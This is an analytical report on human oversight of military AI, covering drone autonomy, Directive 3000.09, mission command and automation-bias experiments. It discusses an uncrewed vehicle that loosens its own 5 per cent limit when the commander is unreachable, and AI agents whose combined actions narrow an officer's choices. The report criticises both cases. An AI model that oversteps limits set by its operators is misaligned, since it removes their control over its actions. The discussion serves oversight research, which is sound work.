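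The gate did not stop this because it checks actions one at a time, and the harm came from their combined effect. The same thing can happen before an attack. An agent might leave old reports out of a summary, point the only free drone at one warehouse and reserve aircraft for five o'clock. At half past four, an officer receives a well-documented proposal to strike the warehouse. The officer can still refuse, but no longer has time to look at any other site.

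Human staffs also drift into decisions this way, but a transport clerk may know about the hospital and telephone someone. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe agency in AI decision-support systems as distributed between humans and machines, which makes it hard to identify one moment of choice.

Limits on the combined effects of the agent's actions would work better than more approval steps, because a person asked for 50 approvals for a weekend's deliveries would start giving them out of habit. The agent would have to stop before it reserved more than half the lorries, removed the last sensor from a road or left any unit without a delivery for a day. Somebody has to think of these limits beforehand and will miss some, so a daily summary of the options that the agent's actions have ruled out would also help.

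### An experiment on who releases the weapon

Few experiments have tested what happens when a person gives up only the final step of an attack. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, put 12 pilots in a flight simulator. They had to follow a flight path, correct faults on a panel of five lights and four gauges, and attack ground targets. The targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, and each shape required a different weapon.

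Each pilot flew three four-minute trials by hand and, in between, two six-minute trials with automated targeting. With partial automation, the computer found the target and selected the weapon, and the pilot decided whether to release it. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon. Six targets appeared in each automated trial, and the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last one. Pilots knew that after the fully automated trial they would have to say how many targets the system had destroyed correctly.

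Pilots responded to faults on the instrument panel in 3.28 seconds on average under partial automation, in which they released the weapon themselves, compared with 3.81 seconds under full automation. But they followed the flight path most accurately when the computer did all the targeting, less accurately under partial automation, and least accurately when they did everything by hand. Both differences between partial and full automation only just reached statistical significance. Pilots reported no difference in workload, although Hancock had expected full automation to be more demanding because they would be responsible for a weapon they did not control.

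According to Hancock, pilots responded faster when they kept control of weapon release because they could look away from the middle of the display, knowing that nothing would fire without their consent. Under full automation, they had to keep watching it in case the computer fired. A person who keeps the last step may therefore have more attention to spare than one who hands it over but remains responsible.

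Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release, but the results support this only weakly. The half-second gain on the instruments came with less accurate flying, which the pilots considered their most important task. The experiment also could not compare targeting, because the pilots did none under full automation. They noticed nearly all of the computer's planted errors, but they had been told to watch, the trial lasted six minutes, and under full automation they noticed only after the weapon had been released.

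The simulator result does not apply directly to terminal guidance as used in Ukraine, where the pilot finds the target and the computer finishes the attack. In the simulator, these roles were reversed.

### The supervision that remains

The order matters most because it may be the last thing a person controls. With a drone, the operator has to identify the target and check what is around it before the drone locks on. With an AI agent, the person giving the order has to specify what must not happen as well as what must. Under mission command, an officer can leave much of this unsaid because a lieutenant will usually realise, for example, that a hospital needs its lorry.

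Limits on time and area still work after contact is lost if they are built into the machine. A drone could abort its attack if it loses sight of the target for two seconds, or stop following a lorry at a set boundary. Some attacks also need a limit on ammunition. In experiments described in *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, the group determines when each bomber acts and keeps attacking until it detects that the target is destroyed. Maven's detectors at one point could not distinguish an intact tank from one without its turret. Bombers using software like that would keep attacking a wreck and anyone who had come to help the crew.

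An abort command is a reassuring safeguard, but it is often less available than others. A supply vehicle can stop if it loses contact, and an AI agent can be made to pause until someone answers. An attack drone with terminal guidance is meant to continue its attack after losing contact, which is why the pilot uses it. A force could still require pilots to keep watching and to break off the attack while they can. It could also forbid them from locking onto a target near civilians when they expect to lose the link early.

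A review after a drone hits the wrong lorry comes too late for the people inside, but it can prevent the same mistake from happening again. Bumblebee's developers collected data from combat flights and sent software updates to the units. An update can correct a fault in every drone at once, but it can also change how a drone behaves after its pilot has got used to it. In a useful review, reviewers would compare the object the pilot marked with the object the drone hit, including in attacks that the unit counted as successes. For an agent, they would compare the officer's original order with everything that had changed by the end of the weekend.

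## What doctrine and policy require humans to keep

Long before they had drones, armies delegated tasks to people they could not watch. Under mission command, a commander states the intent (an operation's purpose, broad method and desired result) and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. The idea dates back about 150 years to the Prussian army and is now NATO's overarching philosophy of command. Commanders may delegate authority but remain responsible for the outcome.

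Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a crossroads so that a refugee convoy can leave by the southern road, but the convoy goes west instead. A good lieutenant moves to the western road, because the order was meant to protect the convoy, and tells the captain once the radio works. A machine whose goal is to hold the crossroads stays there. If its goal were to protect the convoy, it might move, but it might also abandon a wounded platoon that nobody had listed for protection.

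### Do the principles carry over to machines?

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that most of them do. They are reacting to meaningful human control, the disputed standard that humans must understand and shape a use of force well enough to be responsible for it. Definitions of this standard usually require trained operators with clear information and the means and time to intervene, predictable equipment, and accountability throughout the system's life.

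Hepworth and colleagues think this standard assumes too much direct supervision. An enemy can jam the link a person uses to intervene, and waiting for that person loses the speed that was the force's reason for buying the machine. Under "meaningful human command", the commander would set the intent and the limits, and the machine would handle the rest. Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023 with a somewhat different meaning, inspired by advance directives, in which patients decide beforehand how doctors should treat them.

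In 2020, Robert Bunker assessed for the Association of the United States Army which principles of mission command could apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues revised his answers.

| Principle | Bunker's answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in both directions | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Shared understanding of the task | Applies in part | Applies, if the commander can be confident in how the machine works |
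| Following the commander's intent | Applies in part | Applies |
| Orders that set a goal and leave the method open | Applies in part | Applies |
| Disciplined initiative | Applies in part | Applies within set limits |
| Accepting risk | Applies | Applies |

The revisions rest largely on a fictional case that the team wrote, so they are weak evidence that real machines would behave this way. The chapter also concedes that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has yet defined what it would mean for a machine. It is therefore too early to conclude that the concept applies to machines. The answer on risk is also doubtful. A machine can calculate a 10 per cent chance of ambush, but accepting that risk means taking responsibility for it, which only the commander can do.

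### The wounded soldier and the fallen tree

In the fictional case, an attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander sends the casualty to hospital on an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly hidden one under trees, and a well-hidden one over steep terrain. The commander chooses the route under trees and prioritises concealment over speed. If a deviation adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

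On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's report of this doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the decision partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as disciplined initiative. On a one-hour journey, the extra two percentage points amount to 72 seconds, and a human driver would surely have taken the detour too. But the good outcome depended on the vehicle loosening its own limits when nobody answered. Would it also have accepted a 40 per cent detour, or driven through a village it had orders to avoid? An enemy could widen the vehicle's authority just by jamming its communications.

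The order was incomplete because it required a notification but didn't cover what to do if the commander was unreachable. One more sentence would have fixed that: "If you cannot reach me, you may add up to 15 per cent, and beyond that you stop and wait." The commander would then be the one choosing the limit, and would have to choose it carefully because stopping might lead to the soldier's death.

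Hepworth and colleagues want to extend their concept to all military AI. Evacuation is an easy case because the vehicle is meant to save its passenger and can stop when the situation is unclear. An attack drone that treated its boundary as flexibly could kill people the commander had deliberately placed outside it. A safer rule for weapons is that a machine that loses contact may do less than its orders allow, but never more.

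The chapter also rightly warns about misplaced trust. A supply vehicle might keep following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its developers rewarded it during training. The soldiers could easily mistake this for loyalty and start to treat the vehicle like a working dog. Mission command encourages people to rely on subordinates they know well, and that habit could mislead them here.

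### When the machine advises the commander

Commanders increasingly base their orders on what software reports. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI shifts much of a headquarters' thinking from staff to software. Staff who used to assemble the picture of the battlefield now mostly interpret one that software has assembled.

Officers normally trust a source because of its record or because its advice matches their experience. Pfaff doubts that either is enough for plans and judgements of enemy intent. A successful plan may have rested on a coincidence in the data, so judging a source by its successes can reward bad reasoning. Relying on experience can reinforce an officer's biases. For example, a commander who expects an attack from the north will find a warning about the north convincing and may dismiss a correct one about the south.

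Pfaff would judge the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits its environment. In one of his examples, a model flags armoured vehicles that are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. The soldiers suspect a feint or a hidden asset, such as an air-defence battery, and use the model to look for radio signals and supply movements that could support either explanation. This keeps them reasoning instead of just approving a finished answer. But "good fit" is much harder to specify in an order or a contract than a 5 per cent limit.

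### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on the human role is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although some officials and commentators say it does. It requires senior leaders to approve some autonomous weapons but exempts others, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against missiles.

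The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the US told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. It also depends on the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. That is reasonable, since a single standard could hardly suit both a missile interceptor and a planned strike on a warehouse. But because the directive sets no minimum, an officer cannot tell from it whether 20 seconds is too short for the warehouse strike.

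*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, criticises the same vagueness and adds that senior officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". A U.S. Congress provision, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, covers notifying lawmakers of such waivers.

The directive governs weapon systems, which limits the delegated tasks it covers. It applies to weapons that select and engage targets on their own, such as an air-defence system in automatic mode. It also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, in which software may find, rank or home in on targets as long as an operator selects them. The directive therefore covers terminal guidance on a drone and a program that ranks targets aboard an armed drone. It generally does not cover the same program on a headquarters server, even if the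 program's list determines where the drone flies. Most of the Maven Smart System's work resembles the server program's and falls outside the directive.

The boundary is unclear even for weapons. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of each tank. Tan imagines a drone swarm sent against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If they hunt for the tanks one by one, the drones may attack some that were never in the formation, and it is unclear whether the operator's original choice still applies to those attacks. Tan also finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps for a commander.

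### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), keeps commanders accountable but calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no updated directive appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

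A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or the targeting recommendations of decision-support systems. It makes sense to ask about them together, because software that wrongly recommends a strike on an allied position can lead to the same deaths as a weapon that picks the position itself.

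Congress may close part of the gap. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

The Senate committee's version gives more detail on what human judgement requires (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Systems would have to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses, and AI would not be allowed to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the testing office that would have to check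 the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Several of these requirements suit weapons better than decision support. A stop button is useful on a drone, but an officer has nothing to stop when software leaves an outdated military label on a school without alerting anyone. For decision support, the records of data and logic are probably the most valuable requirement. The provisions were not yet law in late October, when Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering safeguards.

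### Other governments and alliances

The American directive is narrower than several international texts, but those texts mostly ask for less, or bind nobody.

| Text | Tasks it reaches | What people should keep | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | All military AI, including decision support | Trained users, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, the ability to switch systems off | Voluntary |
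| UN expert draft, 2025 version | Selecting and engaging targets without human intervention | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Under negotiation |
| NATO principles, 2021 | All AI in defence | Clear human responsibility, the ability to notice and stop unintended behaviour | Political commitment |
| UK policy, 2022 and 2024 | All defence AI, with an added requirement for weapons | Clear responsibility, users who understand the output, human involvement in weapons | Internal policy |
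| Chinese position papers, 2018 to 2022 | Mainly weapons | Human control, in general terms | Diplomatic position |

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It is the broadest of these texts and explicitly covers software that fuses intelligence or advises commanders. Under it, states should train users to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. An early version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the November 2023 revision omitted this. The declaration is voluntary and sets no numerical standards, so a state could give its analysts an hour of training and still claim to comply.

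The UN experts, who meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have a narrower task. Their decisions need consensus, so one government can block a result. Their 2025 draft covers systems that identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. It would have states limit these systems' targets, area and period of operation. The draft doesn't cover software that only nominates a target, because a person still orders the attack. The UN aimed for a binding treaty by 2026, but Tan found the core aims still unmet in July, partly because governments disagree about definitions.

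Under NATO's principles, AI should be explainable, reliable and governable at every stage, from detection to execution. These principles have mattered more since 2025, when the alliance bought its own version of Maven. But member states, which own most of the forces, decide the details.

The United Kingdom is more specific. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and the government says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous ones. A Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 covers AI across defence and makes named senior officers responsible for its use. In principle, a British planning tool therefore needs a responsible owner and users who understand its output, even if it never controls a weapon. As in the United States, commanders decide how long those users must spend on a recommendation.

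Less is known about China. In 2018 it supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons but defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. One criterion was that nobody could stop the weapon once started, so the ban would not cover a drone with an off switch. Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria technologically and logically implausible. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

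China has published no detailed equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders must largely infer its rules for decision support. Chinese military media have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent or make operational decisions. These weaknesses give the Chinese military a strong reason to want AI advice, but they would also make it hardest for the officers who most need that advice to question it.

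### "AI-first" and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. It set up fast-track projects, including one to build AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to executing strikes, and told the Pentagon to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to retest a planning aid each time its model changes. The strategy also called for contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a company's AI.

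This last demand led to an open dispute with Anthropic, which supplied its model Claude to the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models are too unreliable to select and engage targets without a human, and that the law had not kept up with AI's surveillance capabilities. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for unlawful uses, that the law and its own policies already set the limits, and that a private company should not have a say over lawful military operations.

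Neither side gave way by Hegseth's deadline of 27 February. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. These early rulings left the main legal questions open.

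The June memorandum then turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. No company may have the ability to block or disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or to materially change one without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) takes this to include companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is less definite, since it refers to a repeated pattern of conduct and does not explicitly mention usage limits. Companies that depend on government contracts will still probably not want to risk imposing such limits.

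The Pentagon and Anthropic each have a reasonable point. A military cannot plan an operation around software that its supplier might switch off partway through, and voters can remove a government but not a company's board. But Anthropic knew its model's weaknesses better than most buyers could, and "lawful" is a low standard when the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

The dispute also had little bearing on decision support. Claude reportedly suggested targets in the war with Iran, which began the day after the deadline. Neither of Anthropic's limits prohibited that use as long as an officer approved each strike, so a complete win for the company would not have changed it.

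### Does decision support need its own rules?

Those who think existing rules suffice can point out that targeting procedures apply whatever tool the staff uses. Someone must validate the target, estimate civilian harm, take legal advice and approve the attack, whether Maven or a person nominated the target. Commanders remain responsible. At Minab, officers had reportedly ignored warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and a new rule would not have helped if they had ignored it too. Existing guidance also partly covers decision support, because a 2024 Pentagon manual addresses the operational testing of AI-enabled systems.

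Broad new rules could also do harm. "Mission planning" might include a program that schedules fuel lorries. If a headquarters used 40 such programs, each updated weekly, a rule requiring senior officials to review every update would produce 2,080 reviews a year, or about eight each working day. The officials would soon approve them out of habit.

But existing procedures were written for staffs in which people did most of the work, on the assumption that someone would read the reports. They do not require anyone to check who set the score above which a building goes on the list, how many targets the software misses at dusk, or which plans it removed before anyone saw them. A commander can follow every step correctly and still approve a nomination supported only by a record from 2012.

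Simply extending Directive 3000.09 would not solve this. Its central requirement is human judgement over the use of force, which an officer can formally satisfy by clicking "approve". Three advocacy groups, in a letter by Carson, Steinhauser and Beall (2026), urge Congress to keep humans in control of "lethal decisions". That wording has the same weakness, because software may already have chosen the target, the weapon and the time before an officer faces a decision that everyone would call lethal.

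A narrower rule, covering only software that nominates, ranks or recommends targets for attack, would be easier to defend. It would exclude logistics software, such as that used for fuel lorries. Staff would have to see the source and date of each fact, know the software's error rates under the mission's conditions, and keep a record of what it filtered out. Developers would repeat a fixed set of tests after each update and report the results to senior officials only if they were worse than before. The Senate committee's proposals on records and near misses nearly cover part of this rule. A force could adopt the rest in its own targeting manuals without waiting for Congress or a treaty. It could also set a minimum review time for each kind of target, which all these texts omit.

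## Over-reliance and unwarranted distrust among military users

Even with a minimum review time, some officers would still accept bad advice and others would still reject good advice. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who reports a crane lorry as a rocket launcher because the software labelled it one makes an error of commission, which means following wrong advice. An analyst who overlooks a real launcher because the software didn't draw a box around it makes an error of omission. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when the evidence favours following it.

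A user can reject a machine's output for good reason, without being averse to the machine. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on to his superiors. He was right, and he had reason to doubt the warning because it showed only a handful of missiles. The crew of the Vincennes had no such reason when they disregarded their ship's data on the Iranian airliner.

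Leaving an automated system alone is sometimes the safest choice. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle for a safe take-off, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But the Navy has tested that computer on one narrow task over many thousands of launches, and no targeting system has a comparable record.

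### Why people stop checking

Checking a decision-support system's output takes attention, and a duty officer with three screens and a radio will pay the least attention to the screen that has caused no trouble. This is sensible up to a point, because an aid that needs a full check every time saves no work. But the officer has to decide how much to check before knowing whether an output is wrong.

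Time pressure makes a full check even harder. An officer with ten seconds can read a label but has no time to read the radio report it is based on. Accepting the label takes one click, while rejecting it requires a reason and perhaps a call to a superior.

Long runs of correct output gradually make users less alert. After 500 correct labels, an analyst has good reason to expect the next one to be correct and has had no practice at spotting a wrong one. The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues cites a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. The comparison supports a slightly different point, that people are less alert with an aid that performs steadily than with one they have seen fail.

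Orders, like inattention, can lead staff to accept a system's recommendations without scrutiny. If a headquarters tells its analysts to accept any nomination above a certain score, those who do so are following procedure, and training them to be more sceptical will change nothing. Kahn and colleagues interpret Israel's use of Lavender in this way. They consider the early reports of reviews lasting seconds probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. This is hard to reconcile with the account of the officer who described 20-second reviews, but it fits that of the officer who said that junior militants did not justify more effort.

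Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, look for the causes of automation bias in the user, the technical design and the organisation. A recent near miss shows how hard it can be to tell these causes apart. Lillis and Cohen (September 2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe how an entirely false report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce it. The military began preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One source thought the incident had almost started a war.

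Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, considers this a textbook case of automation bias. It may be, but nobody has disclosed how the analyst used the AI or how the error was discovered. The analyst might have trusted a false summary, or might have skipped a check that the unit never required. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies war games at Stanford, told Keating that bad officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

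Keating also describes automation bias as a paradox in which total errors fall while the share attributable to humans rises, but this can happen without any bias. If machines cause 80 accidents a year and people cause 20, and better machines cause only 10, the human share rises from 20 to 67 per cent although nobody has become more careless. A better test of over-reliance is how often people accept wrong output when they could have recognised it as wrong.

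### The arithmetic of uncaught errors

The errors that reach the commander depend on both the machine and the reviewer:

uncaught errors = machine's error rate × share of errors the human misses

Suppose an old system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its wary users catch 80 per cent of the errors. Then 2 per cent of its recommendations (0.10 × 0.20) are wrong and go through. A new system is wrong only 4 per cent of the time, but its users have come to trust it and catch only 40 per cent of the errors. Now 2.4 per cent of recommendations (0.04 × 0.60) are wrong and go through, slightly more than before, even though the new system is more accurate.

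Users of the new system would have to catch at least half of its errors to do as well as before. Whether real users catch that many has to be measured, and the answer probably differs between a detector whose boxes an analyst can compare with the film and a planning aid whose reasoning is hidden. The example shows only that a buyer cannot determine whether a new system is safer by testing the software alone, and also has to test the people using it.

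The same formula applies to omissions. If a detector misses 10 per cent of launchers and the analyst overlooks 90 per cent of those, 9 per cent of all launchers go unnoticed. The analyst is likely to overlook a large share of what the detector misses, because there is no alert to examine and the analyst may not be looking at that part of the film.

The number of uncaught errors also depends on the volume of recommendations. At a rate of 2 per cent, there would be one uncaught error a day among 50 recommendations and 20 among 1,000. A headquarters that buys software to speed up its targeting is likely to see that increase in volume.

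A reviewer with poor judgement can also have a high catch rate. One who decides by coin toss will, on average, catch half of the new system's errors. If 40 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, this reviewer will accept about 20 of them and reject about 480 of the 960 correct ones. Some of those 480 may be warnings of an attack on the reviewer's own side. Any measure of supervision should therefore include both the share of wrong advice that people reject and the share of correct advice that they accept.

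### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people's background in AI affects their willingness to follow advice. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, Japan and Australia. The samples were representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

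Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. In each of ten further rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. After answering, participants received a recommendation from a supposed team member, except in a control condition, and could then change their answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

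According to the 2023 preprint, people changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the modelled rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent among those with more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and those who know it well come closest to the right level of trust.

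The drop at the top is less certain than it looks. The model treats the log-odds of changing an answer, ln[p/(1 − p)], as a curve in the background score b, which runs from 0 to 1:

log-odds = constant + 1.289b − 1.547b²

This formula gives 20 per cent at b = 0 and 16 per cent at b = 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 it gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background. Few participants scored near the top, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The rise from the bottom to the middle is therefore based on much more data than the fall after it.

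Changing an answer could be reasonable. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so about half of it was wrong however they described the adviser, but participants did not know this. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so a person who always followed it would have changed about 50 per cent of answers. Participants changed 23 per cent, which suggests that they kept their own answer more often than not when the advice contradicted it, even when they had little basis for it.

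The results on competence and trust are more useful for training. People who got every practice picture wrong later changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after receiving the algorithm's advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. The perfect scorers changed about 20 per cent of their answers when the algorithm's testing was extensive and 16 per cent when it was incomplete, while the weakest scorers made little distinction. People who distrusted AI in general also largely ignored the information about testing. Publishing good test results may therefore fail to persuade the most sceptical officers.

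### The West Point comparison

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets knew considerably more about AI than the civilians and were both more enthusiastic about its benefits and more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed.

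The paper reports several rates that look alike but measure different things.

| Measure | Civilians | Cadets | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the first answer | 23% | 14% | All rounds with advice, human or AI, right or wrong |
| Changed the first answer, in the comparison of advisers | 11.6% | 6.5% | Not stated |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice |
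| The same, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% | Easier rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 45.1% | 44.4% | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice |

Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians on either measure, so the comparison holds despite the unexplained difference between the first two rows. The 9.0 and 18.2 per cent figures are compatible because the AI was wrong in about half the rounds. The fourth row is the right one for estimating uncaught errors, since it counts only rounds that contained an error. The researchers used the easier rounds because the pictures in them showed enough to recognise the correct answer.

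Cadets also responded to the description of the adviser, changing 8.5 per cent of their answers when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Civilians changed almost equal shares, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Neither group made a statistically significant distinction between human and AI advisers. The advice from the well-tested adviser was no more accurate in this experiment, so the cadets were responding to a claim they could not verify. Kahn and colleagues interpret their response as well-calibrated trust. Considering an adviser's testing is a good habit, but a vendor can also describe a detector as extensively tested when it has been tested only in the desert.

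The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. The AI gave correct advice in about half of the easier rounds, so 45 per cent of all easier rounds would be about 90 per cent of those with correct advice. That figure is so high that it probably includes participants whose first answer was already correct and who kept it when the AI agreed, which is not aversion.

During practice, civilians got 52 per cent of answers right and cadets 77 per cent. If their first answers were just as accurate afterwards, civilians rejected about 80 per cent of the correct advice that contradicted them, and cadets about 50 per cent. These estimates are rough, and the one for cadets rests on only about 60 rounds, but they cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that the two groups were equally averse. They suggest that cadets may have been better at both accepting good advice and refusing bad advice.

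### What the cadets' advantage might mean

The cadets' better practice scores could explain why they resisted wrong advice. Someone who can recognize the shape of a wing has less reason to believe an algorithm that gets it wrong. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained. But five practice pictures measure skill only coarsely, so the adjustment probably missed some of the difference in skill.

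Kahn and colleagues' preferred explanation is the cadets' military and AI training, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the AI part of this explanation, because participants' background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The earlier survey of 9,000 adults gives little support either. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along the Dunning-Kruger curve, near well-calibrated trust, but the cadets' average background score was 0.41, and the survey's fitted curve shows willingness to change answers peaking at about 0.42. The two studies weighted the score differently, so the match is approximate, but on that curve cadets should have been among the most willing to change their answers.

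Other differences between the civilians and the cadets could matter. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after millions of people had seen chatbots give fluent but false answers. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is sound, but the experiment measures trust in an adviser as well as skill at identifying aircraft, and three years of chatbots may have raised or lowered that trust. The civilians also came from nine countries, and 43 per cent of them were men, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets. Fewer than half of the cadets invited by the course director took part, in return for a small amount of course credit.

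The number of errors is also small, with cadets following wrong AI advice 20 times. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the adjusted rates are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians. Because these do not overlap, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but its size remains uncertain.

The task is the study's greatest weakness for military purposes. Ten pictures in a 12-minute survey cannot produce the long run of correct output that makes people stop checking, and the advice was wrong far more often than any system in service should be. Participants had no superior present, no one waiting for their answer, and no lives at stake. The study also could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to notice something the adviser had failed to mention. It is reasonable evidence that future officers do not automatically believe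 an algorithm, but it provides little evidence of how the same officers would behave after six months with software that is nearly always right.

### Loss of skill

People who rarely do a task become worse at it, and reviewing a system's work takes much the same skills as doing the work by hand. If a system has a steady error rate of 4 per cent, and an analyst who could once catch 80 per cent of its errors now catches 50 per cent, the rate of uncaught errors rises from 0.8 to 2 per cent without any change in the software's test results.

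Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, extend this concern to commanders. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* (a glance of the eye) for a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that this ability develops through practice and that deferring to AI removes the practice. They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on similar models and nobody is left to notice what those models miss. Their argument is theoretical and includes no measurements of commanders. Still, the second warning matters in practice, because a second opinion from another headquarters is of little use if its staff got their view from the same software.

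Direct evidence of skill loss in the armed forces is mixed. The Army's briefing on Patriot attributed officers' weaker skill at tracking aircraft to years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. But students in the Berlin experiment diagnosed faults just as well after losing their aids, though they had used them for only two hours. Skills developed over years might also fade over years, and a laboratory session can't reproduce such a slow decline.

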